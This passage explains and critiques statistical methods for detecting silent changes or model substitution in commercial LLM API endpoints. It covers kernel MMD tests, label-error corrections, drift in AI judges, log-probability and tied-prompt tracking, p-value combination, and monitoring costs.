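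If $\kappa$ is 1 for identical responses and 0 otherwise, this is the collision formula behind the l2 test. *AgentProv* (2026) uses this exact-match kernel on an AI agent's choices among a fixed set of tools, where the estimate reduces to the squared l2 distance between observed frequencies. For long texts, the exact-match kernel has the same problem as any other collision count.

The Hamming kernel instead counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. Let $P_i(v)$ and $Q_i(v)$ be the probabilities that the two systems put token $v$ in position $i$. The squared MMD is then

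$$\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_v \big(P_i(v) - Q_i(v)\big)^2 .$$

The test compares $L$ distributions over single tokens, one for each position, instead of one distribution over whole strings. Two different responses often share a few tokens in the same positions, so most pairs provide some evidence.

The Hamming kernel can miss a shift because it ignores how tokens combine. Suppose a system answers "red car" or "blue bike" with equal probability, and an update changes the answers to "red bike" or "blue car". The two versions have no response in common, so the l1 distance is 2. But each word is as likely as before in its position, so the MMD is zero.

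A kernel that counts every substring two responses share would detect this change. This kernel is slow to compute, but its MMD is zero only if the distributions are equal. The exact-match kernel has the same theoretical guarantee, but it is little help when no responses match.

### The Model Equality Testing experiments

Gao and colleagues tested these kernels on altered versions of five open models. They quantized some versions to 4 or 8 bits per weight and ran others at 16 bits (fp16) instead of 32. They also watermarked some, biasing the choice of tokens so that the provider can later recognise its own text. Each prompt asked the model to continue one of 25 Wikipedia snippets, in five languages, for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. A batch held 250 responses, an average of ten per prompt, and the test compared only responses to the same prompt.

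At the 5% level, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% across the alterations. It outperformed other tests, including a chi-squared statistic that is a constant multiple of $Z$ and the l1 distance between observed frequencies. In a separate comparison of kernels on Wikipedia prompts, the exact-match kernel detected watermarking and quantization only 3% to 6% of the time. On programming problems, it detected 4-bit quantization 77% of the time, presumably because code completions repeat more often.

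Gao and colleagues also varied response length from 1 to 50 tokens while keeping 250 responses per batch. The l1 and chi-squared tests gained a little power up to five tokens, then lost power rapidly. The Hamming test retained power best, followed by the substring kernel.

Another kernel used edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one response into the other. With this kernel, the test's power for Llama-3 8B was only 14% to 16%. The kernel's similarity score falls exponentially with the number of edits, so two responses ten edits apart score almost zero, and the kernel behaves much like one that only counts exact matches.

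The median hides large differences between models. These are the Hamming test's results with ten responses per prompt:

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |

The 8-bit results for Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B are barely distinguishable from false alarms. The test was also weak against fp16, and its power rose slowly with batch size, while the other tests eventually detected that change every time. Gao and colleagues infer that the two precisions differ in ways the Hamming kernel doesn't capture. The difference may matter to users, because Llama-3.1 8B solved 67% of a set of programming problems at full precision and 39% at fp16.

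The test was more sensitive to other changes. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It detected a change in temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5 at least 97% of the time.

These results come from comparing tokens, but commercial endpoints often return only text. Tokens are also unreliable categories if the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, may change. Suppose the old tokenizer treats "goblins" as one token and the new one splits it in two. Every later token shifts by one position, so the Hamming kernel shows a large difference between identical texts.

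Comparing characters avoids this problem but reduces power. For Llama-3 8B, power against 4-bit quantization fell from 93% to 38%, and raising it to 100% took 50 responses per prompt. Comparing characters still always detected the substitution of a model from another family.

### The audit of 31 endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the character test to 31 endpoints where nine providers served Llama models. They accepted either full precision or fp16 as faithful, so the test rejected an endpoint only if it differed from both at the 1% level. They repeated each test ten times and failed an endpoint if at least half of the repeats rejected it. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four from Perplexity and all four from Amazon Bedrock. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

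One of the eleven, Amazon's Llama-3 70B endpoint, is doubtful. Its rejection rate is 32% in the main results, which is a pass, but 58% in the combined results. The paper describes both as using the same Wikipedia prompts, and the combined test has the stricter threshold, so the combined rate should have been lower.

Passing the audit was weak evidence that a provider was serving the model faithfully. The test required a difference from both precisions, which reduced its power so much that, on Wikipedia prompts, it would have flagged an 8-bit version of Llama-3 8B only 7% of the time. Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company and states that the company had no access to the research before publication.

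The MMD also measures how large a difference is. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, both at a distance of 0.03. Larger distances tended to go with larger differences in programming accuracy, but distance explained only 39% of the variation. Some pairs of endpoints that both failed nearly every problem were still far apart because they failed in different ways.

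### A less favourable replication

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that developed DELVE, tried the Hamming test on providers who might be hiding a substitution. On smaller models with quantized weights, its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to the 5% false-alarm rate. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' figure for the 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B, but not with their 79% for Llama-3 8B. The 77.4% median also includes watermarking and 4-bit quantization, which are generally easier to detect.

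The test had more power on the larger models, but a provider could remove that power by substituting only some responses. When 20% of responses came from the 8-bit version, the test did no better than chance. As with Anthropic's misrouted requests, the differences in probability shrink in proportion to the share of responses affected. Because this test measures the squares of those differences, a 20% share reduces the signal to 4% of its full size, and the test needs roughly 25 times as many responses for the same power.

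Cai and colleagues also object that honest deployments of one model can differ considerably, so a rejection may reflect different serving software. They name Together AI as an example but give no measurements, and that company's endpoints passed Gao and colleagues' audit. The objection is still sound, and it matters most when an observer compares an endpoint with a local copy, because an endpoint compared with its own past will often have run the same software both times.

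Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't restore exact matching. When Cai and colleagues compared several commercial services with their own copies of Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 9B, no service matched the outputs of either model on all 100 prompts.

They also trained classifiers to tell quantized models from the originals, using 10,000 responses from each version. Accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing. But a classifier labels each response separately, while a kernel test can combine slight differences across hundreds of responses. Gao and colleagues' test detected the 8-bit version of Llama-3 70B every time, although on different prompts.

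### Errors in assigned labels

Sorting responses into a few meaningful types makes the result easier to interpret than an MMD, but it requires labelling each response. Researchers usually do this with keyword rules that match phrases such as "I cannot", or with an AI judge, which is another language model instructed to assign the labels.

For refusals, a labeller's sensitivity $s_1$ is the probability that it labels a real refusal as a refusal, and its specificity $s_0$ is the probability that it labels any other response correctly. If the true refusal rate is $p$, the observed rate is

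$$(1 - s_0) + (s_1 + s_0 - 1)\,p ,$$

a standard relationship that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI judges. If both error rates stay the same, labelling errors don't cause extra false alarms, but they multiply the difference between the batches by $J = s_1 + s_0 - 1$.

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared labellers with human judgements of 200 responses. Keyword matching missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. Its sensitivity was 56.4% and its specificity was 96.2%, which gives $J = 0.53$. A judge trained to recognise refusals had a sensitivity of 92.6% and a specificity of 87.7%, which gives $J = 0.80$.

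Monitoring with the better judge doesn't always take fewer responses. Detecting a rise in refusals from 3% to 4% takes about 5,300 responses per batch with perfect labels, about 30,000 with the keyword rule and about 31,000 with the trained judge. The trained judge finds more of the refusals but also labels 12.3% of other responses as refusals. When refusals are rare, these false positives outnumber the real refusals and make the rise harder to detect. The responses in that study came from biosecurity prompts, so the error rates on ordinary traffic may differ.

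The problem grows as the event gets rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if 0.1% of items violate a policy, a 0.1% false-positive rate makes about half of the detections false. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge with low sensitivity, which found only about a fifth of the faults in a commercial agent's conversations. The paper argues that when such a judge finds no faults, the true fault rate could be almost anything.

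Inverting the formula gives an estimate of the true rate, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. This correction helps in reporting the size of a change, but it doesn't make the test more powerful. If the error rates are the same for both batches, the correction subtracts the same constant from each observed rate and divides both by $J$, which leaves the $z$ statistic unchanged.

### When errors depend on the system

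The assumption of equal error rates can fail when an update changes the style of responses. Suppose an assistant refuses 10% of requests before and after an update, but the new version declines less directly. If a keyword rule catches 90% of the old refusals and 56% of the new ones, the observed rate falls from 9% to 5.6%. With 2,000 responses per batch, $z$ is about −4.1. The test correctly detects a change in the output distribution, but the actual refusal rate has not fallen.

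*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports a disagreement of this kind on harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. For a base model, which is not trained to follow instructions, keyword matching gave a refusal rate of 0.4% and the safety classifier LlamaGuard-3 gave 3.2%. For fine-tuned versions, LlamaGuard-3 usually gave the lower rate, so the measured effect of fine-tuning depends on the labeller.

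AI judges have the same problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B, using Mistral Large to judge whether answers were correct. On mathematics questions, the true accuracies differed by 0.3 percentage points, but the judge's labels showed a gap of 4.6 points in the opposite direction. On biology questions, the judge's $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's.

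Correcting both models with one set of error rates can make the comparison worse, because the correction divides any mismatch by $J$. Fiedler found that in one of the two subjects, this correction favoured the wrong model with high confidence. An analyst who wants to identify what changed, not just detect a change, needs people to label a random sample from each batch.

### New kinds of response

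An update can also produce responses that fit none of the existing categories. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives the example of a model asking for the text it is supposed to classify, which is neither a refusal nor an answer. The study labels such replies "ambiguous". If a labeller can only choose between "refuses" and "complies", a rise in clarifying questions will look like a change in one or the other.

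The middle categories are also the hardest to label. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two people labelled 500 responses and agreed 97% of the time on refusals, 79% on compliance and 49% on partial refusals. A test that relies on a change in partial refusals therefore depends on the least reliable labels.

Including an "anything else" category from the start keeps the test valid, and a sudden rise in that category is a reason to read those responses. Adding a category because it looks common in the new batch invalidates the test, since chance alone will make something look common. The analyst can instead define categories from the pooled responses, without knowing which batch each came from. A permutation test then remains valid because reshuffling the batch labels doesn't change the pool.

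The judge may refuse to label a response or return something unreadable. *JudgeSense* (2026) warns that software written to recognise one model family's refusals can report a refusal rate of zero for every other family. Dropping the unlabelled responses can also hide a change, because an update that makes answers more offensive may make the judge decline to label more of them. Counting "no label" as a category keeps that increase in the data.

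### When the judge itself changes

Many AI judges run on the same kind of commercial endpoint as the systems they evaluate, so they can change without notice too. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000. All five comparisons between an older judge and a newer one showed a significant shift in average scores. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average by 133 points on the same essays, and a monitoring team that switched judges between batches would have mistaken this for a sharp drop in quality.

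A simple precaution is to store the responses and have one version of the judge label both batches, in mixed order. This keeps the test valid even if the judge is inaccurate, because the same rule applies to every response. But the old judge may no longer be available. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 during the study, after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones.

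The replacement judge may also be much worse at telling responses apart. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave research proposals to successive versions of three open models. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. Its written comments were specific to each proposal, and the number of defects it listed still separated flawed proposals from sound ones, so the failure was in turning the assessment into a score. Scoring both batches with this judge would be an extreme case of merging categories and would leave almost no difference to detect.

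Zhang and Yang recommend making about 200 trial calls on known examples before trusting a new judge. If its scores have only shifted up or down, recalibration is enough. If it ranks responses in a different order, the analyst has to rescore the old responses. If it gives nearly all responses the same score, it is unusable.

A newer judge isn't reliably stricter or better. One of the three updates made the judge more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax on four datasets. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next gave a robust improvement.

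Relabelling old responses is impractical when a judge scores live traffic continuously. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) instead uses anchors, which are fixed responses that people have already scored. The current judge rescores an anchor after every few live responses. The monitored system can't affect the anchors, so any change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge.

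Li runs one test on the live scores and another on the anchors, both designed for continuous checking. If the anchor test raises an alarm first, or within a set number of responses after the live test does, the method attributes the change to the judge. Otherwise it attributes a live alarm to the system. The waiting period is needed because a changed judge also distorts the live scores, and the live test may detect this first.

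In simulations built from real scores, Li replaced the judge Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash after 300 of 1,200 responses. With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five responses, the method detected the new judge in all 60 runs. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every twenty responses, it did so in only four. The method never attributed the change to the system, partly because the new judge was more lenient and the live test checked only for falling scores.

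A stricter scoring prompt, which lowered the live scores too, was a harder case. Li's method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 91 of 120 runs with a waiting period of 50 responses, and in 110 with a period of 300. On a second dataset, of summaries, the method was correct in all 120 runs with the longer period. In half of these runs the system had also got worse, but Li still counts "judge" as correct because the live scores could no longer be trusted. A team would have to recalibrate the judge before it could detect the system's real decline.

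With too few anchors, the method can attribute a change in the judge to the system, which can be worse than missing the change. In another simulation, with 50 anchors and a large artificial change in the judge, it made this error in 48 of 60 runs. In a simple before-and-after check using Sunkavalli's essays, rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts between judges, but the smallest shift, of 19 points, took about 100.

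Anchors also can't show how the judge handles responses unlike any the old system wrote. An unchanged judge may score every anchor as before and still mislabel a new style of refusal, so people need to label some responses from each new batch.

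## Choosing prompts whose answers form a small set

An observer who chooses the prompts can ask questions with few possible answers, so ordinary tests for counts work without a similarity measure or a judge. For example, "Name a random number between 1 and 100" has 100 valid answers, and most language models use only a few of them.

In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models ten such questions in four languages, up to 30 times each. For a typical combination of model, question and language, the most common answer made up 71% of responses. Asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while the most common answer was 47 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 53 for Llama 3.3. The 326,047 responses cost $34.44.

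These habits differ enough between models to help identify them. With the threshold set so that false alarms and misses were equally common, the error rate was 23.3% using one question in one language, 10.6% using eight combinations of question and language, and 7.3% using all 40 combinations. Even 7.3% is too high for a monitor that runs every hour. The error rate may also be higher in practice, because Bruckner compared each model with itself using alternate responses from one collection run, which leaves out variation between days.

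### Comparing first-token probabilities

Some endpoints return log probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely tokens. Log probabilities carry far more information than the sampled token. Suppose a token's probability rises from 30% to 31%. Detecting this by counting answers requires about 33,000 responses per batch. The token's log probability rises by 0.033. If single readings have a standard deviation of 0.02, this change is 3.7 standard errors from zero with ten readings per batch.

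*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* builds a test on this. The observer repeatedly sends the one-letter prompt "x", asks for one token of output, and records the log probabilities of the top tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them. If a token is missing from one response's list, the method gives it the lowest value on that list. Let $k$ be the number of tokens that appear on any list, and let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be token $i$'s average log probabilities in the two batches. The test statistic is

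$$S = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}|a_i - b_i| .$$

A permutation test that keeps each response's log probabilities together gives the p-value.

The study evaluated the method on TinyChange, a benchmark that alters the weights of open models by fine-tuning, pruning or adding noise, in steps from tiny to drastic. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a comparison with an altered model scores higher than a comparison of the original with itself, where 0.5 is chance. With ten responses per prompt in each batch, log-probability tracking had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for rerunning 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for the Hamming test from Model Equality Testing. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All the methods were poor at detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less per step.

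For monitoring commercial endpoints, the study replaced the permutation test with a separate alarm rule. It sent one request an hour, compared each 24-hour window with the one before, and raised an alarm only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. The second condition prevents alarms from endpoints that always fluctuate a lot. The first is demanding, because $S = 1$ means that token probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. A single step of fine-tuning would almost certainly not trigger this rule, so the benchmark's sensitivity doesn't apply to the field results.

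Over more than four months, the rule flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Nine were on Fireworks' 14 endpoints and 11 were on Chutes' 71. All but three were in models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. The rule flagged none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints in a combined 6.9 years of observation, although a true rate of 0.43 per endpoint per year would still produce no alarms 5% of the time.

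No provider confirmed any of these changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Two of the 37 alarms were on free endpoints and duplicated alarms on the paid versions. Another, on a Chutes endpoint, probably came from a superficial tokenizer change, since the token names changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

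The main limitation is access. Of the 710 endpoints that answered on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many providers' models, only 23% returned log probabilities.

### Prompts on which two tokens are tied

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method for detecting small changes in a model using only the returned text. B3IT uses prompts for which two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most probable. At a low temperature, a small change in the model can break the tie and make one token appear every time.

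A model gives each token a score $z_i$, and at temperature $\tau$ the token's probability is proportional to $e^{z_i/\tau}$. If an update changes the scores by small amounts $u_i$, the signal-to-noise ratio in their analysis reduces to

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_p(u)}{\tau^2}.$$

The variance is over tokens, weighted by their probabilities before the update. If the original distribution is known, the best possible test on $m$ responses has an expected z score of about $\sqrt m\,\mathrm{SNR}$.

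Lowering the temperature reduces the denominator but can also reduce the variance. If one token has the highest score, nearly all the probability moves to it as $\tau$ falls. The variance shrinks exponentially, much faster than $\tau^2$, so the ratio tends to zero. If several tokens are tied for the highest score, they share the probability equally at low temperature. Unless the update moves all their scores by the same amount, the variance stays positive and the ratio grows without limit.

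Lowering the temperature can greatly reduce the sample size needed when two tokens are tied. Suppose an update moves the scores of two tied tokens 0.01 apart. Detecting this with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 250,000 responses at temperature 1, 2,500 at temperature 0.1 and 25 at temperature 0.01. If one token's score had been 1 higher before the update, detecting the same shift would take about 14 million responses at temperature 0.1.

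Scores computed with unlimited precision should never tie exactly. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the many ties they found to rounding and to nondeterminism in the serving software. To find tied prompts, they send single-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep any that produce more than one answer. Two equally likely tokens both appear within three draws 75% of the time. If 1% of prompts are tied, finding each one takes about 400 requests with two or three draws per prompt, and about 456 with four.

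With up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, this search found at least one tied prompt on 102 of 131 commercial endpoints. Tied prompts are specific to the model. A tied prompt on one endpoint had 2.4 times the odds of being tied on another provider's endpoint for the same model, but only 1.07 times the odds on an endpoint for a different model.

### How often three new answers raise a false alarm

After finding the tied prompts, the observer samples each one 50 times to learn which tokens it produces, then three more times at each later check. The support-mismatch rule reports a change if any token appears in one set of answers but not the other.

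This rule almost never misses a tie that has collapsed to a single token, because the 50 reference answers will have included the token that disappeared. But it raises many false alarms. If two tokens remain equally likely, three new answers will all be the same with probability $2 \times (1/2)^3 = 25\%$, and the missing token then triggers an alarm. The paper's bound on the false-alarm rate also gives 25% for this case:

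$$k\left(1-\tfrac1k\right)^{m_1} + k\left(1-\tfrac1k\right)^{m_2},$$

where $k = 2$ is the number of tied tokens, $m_1 = 50$ and $m_2 = 3$. The first term is negligible.

The printed algorithm reports a change if any one prompt has a mismatch. With five independent prompts, it would raise a false alarm in $1 - 0.75^5 = 76\%$ of checks. Keeping that rate below 5% would require eight new answers per prompt instead of three. A single prompt with three tied tokens would raise a false alarm in 78% of checks, because three new answers omit at least one of the tokens that often.

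Results may be even worse on real endpoints. If one token has probability 0.9, three new answers all agree about 73% of the time. At temperature 0, the remaining variation comes largely from server load, so answers to three requests sent together may also agree more often than independent draws.

In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues average a distance over five prompts instead of using this rule. In l1 terms, the distance for each prompt is between the reference frequencies and the frequencies among the three new answers. For an even tie between two tokens, that distance is 1 if all three new answers agree and 1/3 if they split two to one. If the system hasn't changed, the average reaches 1 only when the three answers to each of the five prompts agree, which happens about once in 1,000 checks. Averaging therefore removes most of the false alarms, but the average would also usually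 stay below the threshold after an update that breaks only two of the five ties.

On TinyChange, with nine models and this averaged distance, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9. The Hamming test at temperature 0 reached 0.61 for the same cost and 0.88 for about 30 times the cost. B3IT's AUC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87. But an AUC averages over all thresholds, so it doesn't measure power at the very low false-alarm rate that frequent monitoring requires. The benchmark also includes only changes to weights, but providers can also change the system prompt or a safety filter.

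### The 23-day field run

Chauvin and colleagues searched 93 commercial endpoints for tied prompts and monitored the 53 that had at least one. They sent each prompt three times a day for 23 days. They counted a change only when the average l1 distance stayed below 1 for at least four days and then above 1 for at least four more. If days were independent and the ties even, the distance for an unchanged endpoint would almost never stay above 1 for four days in a row.

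Requiring persistence also excludes faults that last less than four days and changes too close to the beginning or end of the run. It can miss broken ties too. Suppose a prompt produced one token 30 times and another 20 times in the reference batch. If all later answers are the more common token, the l1 distance is only 0.8, so an update that resolved every tie this way would never cross the threshold. A replacement model that gave entirely new answers would reach a distance of 2.

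The rule detected eight changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which Together redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a newer, larger model. Two others, to DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, came around the time that Together redirected its own DeepSeek-V3-0324 endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that both providers may have made a similar swap, but Together's changelog is weak evidence of what its competitors did.

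Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year. Although this is nearly three times the rate found by log-probability tracking, the two rates aren't comparable because the studies covered different endpoints and dates and used detection rules with different sensitivity.

Once a change has broken the ties, the observer may have to search for new prompts. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* by using the same prompts on every endpoint. Their system, Stability Monitor, makes 800 requests for a few tokens each, converts the responses to numerical vectors, and runs a permutation test on the distances between them. In trials on a local server, it detected changes in model family, version, serving software and quantization at the next check. A drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect. On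 commercial endpoints, it flagged a change at Parasail in December 2025, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

### Multiple-choice questions and the Cauchy combination test

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a method called *distributional fingerprint auditing* to test relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models. They ask five questions, each with a fixed set of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. For each question, they collect 1,000 answers from a trusted endpoint, usually the developer's own API, and 50 from the relay. A fixed program sorts the answers into categories, including one for invalid answers. Pearson's chi-squared test then gives a p-value for each question.

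To combine the five p-values, the method uses the Cauchy combination test of Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*. With $J$ questions and equal weights, the combined statistic and its p-value are

$$T = \frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\tan\!\big[\pi(\tfrac12 - p_j)\big], \qquad p = \frac12 - \frac{\arctan T}{\pi}.$$

The tangent turns a small p-value into a very large number. If the five p-values are 0.001, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the smallest contributes 318 to the sum and the others together contribute about −1. The combined p-value is 0.005, which is also what a Bonferroni correction gives. So the test is good at detecting a change that affects only one question.

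The Cauchy calculation gains less when the evidence is spread evenly. It combines five p-values of 0.04 into exactly 0.04, while Fisher's method gives 0.0004 if they are independent. But Fisher's method can be badly wrong when the p-values depend on one another, as they may if all the questions went to the same busy server. The Cauchy calculation is much less sensitive to such dependence.

The reason is that each transformed p-value has a standard Cauchy distribution when nothing has changed. The average of standard Cauchy variables is also standard Cauchy if they are independent or all equal, so the formula for $p$ is exact in both cases. Between these extremes, a very large $T$ usually comes from one very large term, and correlation has little effect on how often that happens. Liu and Xie prove that the approximation becomes accurate for small p-values if every pair of underlying test statistics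 is jointly normal. Long, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures*, show that it also holds under weaker conditions.

This protection covers dependence between questions. If the 50 answers to one question depend on each other, for example because the relay caches them, that question's own p-value is wrong and the protection doesn't help.

P-values close to 1 cause another problem. A p-value of 0.999 contributes −318, enough to cancel a p-value of 0.001. Fang, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Heavy-tailed distribution for combining dependent p-values with asymptotic robustness*, warn that such values are common with discrete data. Miao and colleagues' printed algorithm sets a question's p-value to 1 if both endpoints always give the same single answer. The tangent is then negative infinity, so one uninformative question would cancel any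 evidence from the other four. Bruckner saw only one answer in about 31% of combinations of model, question and language, though with at most 30 responses per combination. Fang and colleagues recommend lowering any p-value above 0.99 to 0.99 and adjusting the combined test accordingly. An analyst could also leave out questions with only one observed answer.

### The audits of 16 models

Miao and colleagues tested their method on 16 recent models from ten families. In each of the 240 ordered pairs, one model was advertised and the other was secretly substituted for it. They ran 1,000 audits per pair, each with 250 requests to the suspect endpoint. Most substitutions had an average combined p-value between 0.0001 and 0.001. The hardest to detect was Tencent's Hy3 substituted for GLM-5.3, with an average of about 0.005.

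For the four advertised models reported in detail, the audits were correct more than 99.5% of the time at the 5% level. This figure is an average in which each of the 15 substitutes counts as much as the honest endpoint, so the false-alarm rate could be almost 8%.

The unequal batches could cause such excess alarms, because Pearson's test gives too much weight to a rare answer that falls in the smaller batch. Here one such answer adds about 20 to the statistic, which gives a p-value of about 0.0005 with five observed categories. A permutation test for each question would avoid the error. Miao and colleagues reduce the problem by requesting top-p sampling at 0.8, which excludes the least likely tokens. Some models don't support this setting, and it also hides any change confined to the excluded tokens.

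After rejecting equality, the auditor can try to identify the substitute by comparing the answers with stored records from other models. In simulations, this comparison identified the substitute 99.9% of the time with ten answers per question. When the relay diverted half of its requests to another model, the auditor could estimate that share from 50 answers per question with a typical error of about 6 percentage points. The simulations drew independent answers from the stored records and always included the real substitute among the candidates.

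### Rejections caused by configuration changes

The same test can reject equality when the model is unchanged. Miao and colleagues applied up to 26 configuration changes to each of four models and compared the answers with the original reference batch. Even changes they classed as minor, such as adding a neutral system prompt or slightly changing the temperature, could make the test reject often. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the most stable under these minor changes, with rejection rates of at most 31%.

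Larger changes usually had stronger effects, but not always. Instructions about answer style or format led to rejection of DeepSeek Flash at least 99% of the time. More drastic changes, such as telling the model to choose the first option, always led to rejection of GPT-6 Sol, but some of these changes never led to rejection of Claude Sonnet 5.5 or DeepSeek Flash.

A customer who used these rejections as evidence that a relay had substituted a cheaper model would be making a false accusation. The rejections are still correct for someone monitoring the whole system, because a new system prompt is a real change.

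Bruckner's comparisons of different providers raise the same difficulty. Of 34 pairs of endpoints advertised as serving the same model, ten were farther apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. For example, GPT-4 on Azure and on OpenAI's own API were among the ten, but their distance of 0.39 was below the median of 0.46 for different models. Bruckner therefore overstates the result by describing such endpoints as differing more than two distinct models typically do.

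### What monitoring costs

Cost determines how often an observer can run these tests. DailyBench, a project that ran general benchmarks on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Tests that use very short answers are much cheaper:

| Method | New requests per check | Hourly use for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking, one request an hour | 1 | $0.14 |
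| Log-probability tracking, new batch of ten every hour | 10 | about $1.40 |
| B3IT | 15 | $2.20 |
| Distributional fingerprint auditing | 250 | about $26 to $420 |

The first three rows use GPT-4.1's prices. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* gives the $0.14 figure beside the token count for a complete test of 20 responses, but that price covers only one request an hour. That rate is enough for the study's field rule, which reuses the previous two days of responses. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that running B3IT hourly on the cheaper endpoints in their field run would cost $0.52 a year, plus less than a cent for the initial search.

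The range for distributional fingerprint auditing assumes hourly audits for a year, at the $0.003 to $0.048 per audit that Miao and colleagues estimate. Collecting the reference answers costs another $0.06 to $0.96. Daily audits would cost about $1 to $18 a year.

### Ordinary requests and refusals

All these probes measure the system's answers to a few unusual prompts. Fine-tuning and quantization usually alter weights throughout a model, so even the prompt "x" can reveal them. But a provider can make a safety filter stricter without affecting the answer to "x" or the choice of a random colour. Repeating these probes would not detect that change, even if the assistant had begun refusing many ordinary medical questions.

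Bruckner leaves refusals out of the comparison so that changes to safety filters don't affect which model is identified. Miao and colleagues count invalid answers as a category, but a request to choose a letter gives the assistant little reason to refuse. Other changes can appear only later in a response. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* gives the example of a provider that shortens answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, which may leave the first token's probabilities unchanged.

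The probes also cover reasoning models poorly. These models write out intermediate steps before answering, and some endpoints hide the steps or don't let users turn them off. Bruckner excluded such endpoints, along with several flagship models that used 40 to 60 tokens to produce a one-word answer. Miao and colleagues turned reasoning off where they could and otherwise set it to the lowest level. Neither approach tests the models as people use them for difficult work.

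A dishonest provider could also recognise the probes and send only those requests to the advertised model. The prompt "x" would be easy to spot. Bruckner argues that everyday questions are harder to filter because an auditor can reword them endlessly, but does not test whether rewording changes the answer distributions. Until someone does, an auditor who rewords a question should collect new reference answers using the new wording.

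An observer who cares about refusals has to send requests that the assistant might refuse, and the reasoning behind tied prompts helps in choosing them. If an update shifts the log-odds of refusal equally on every prompt, the evidence from each response is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the refusal probability. A prompt that the assistant refuses half the time then provides about 25 times as much evidence per response as one that it refuses 1% of the time. The dual-use prompts that Claude Opus refused every time in Weidener and colleagues' comparison could not show an increase in refusals.

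## Testing every new batch without accumulating false alarms

An hourly monitor runs 8,760 tests a year. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, an unchanged system will set off about 438 false alarms, or one every 20 hours on average.

Repeating one test as data accumulate also produces extra false alarms. Li re-ran a z test at the 5% level after every new score in streams of AI-judge scores, using a rolling window of recent scores. When nothing changed, the test still raised an alarm on 75% of the streams. On streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

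### Stricter levels and the false discovery rate

The simplest remedy is to run each test at a stricter significance level. An hourly monitor can keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at 5% by using a level of 0.05/8,760, or about 0.000006. Detecting a rise in refusals from 3% to 4% with 80% power then takes about 19,500 responses per batch instead of 5,300, a modest increase for a level nearly 9,000 times stricter.

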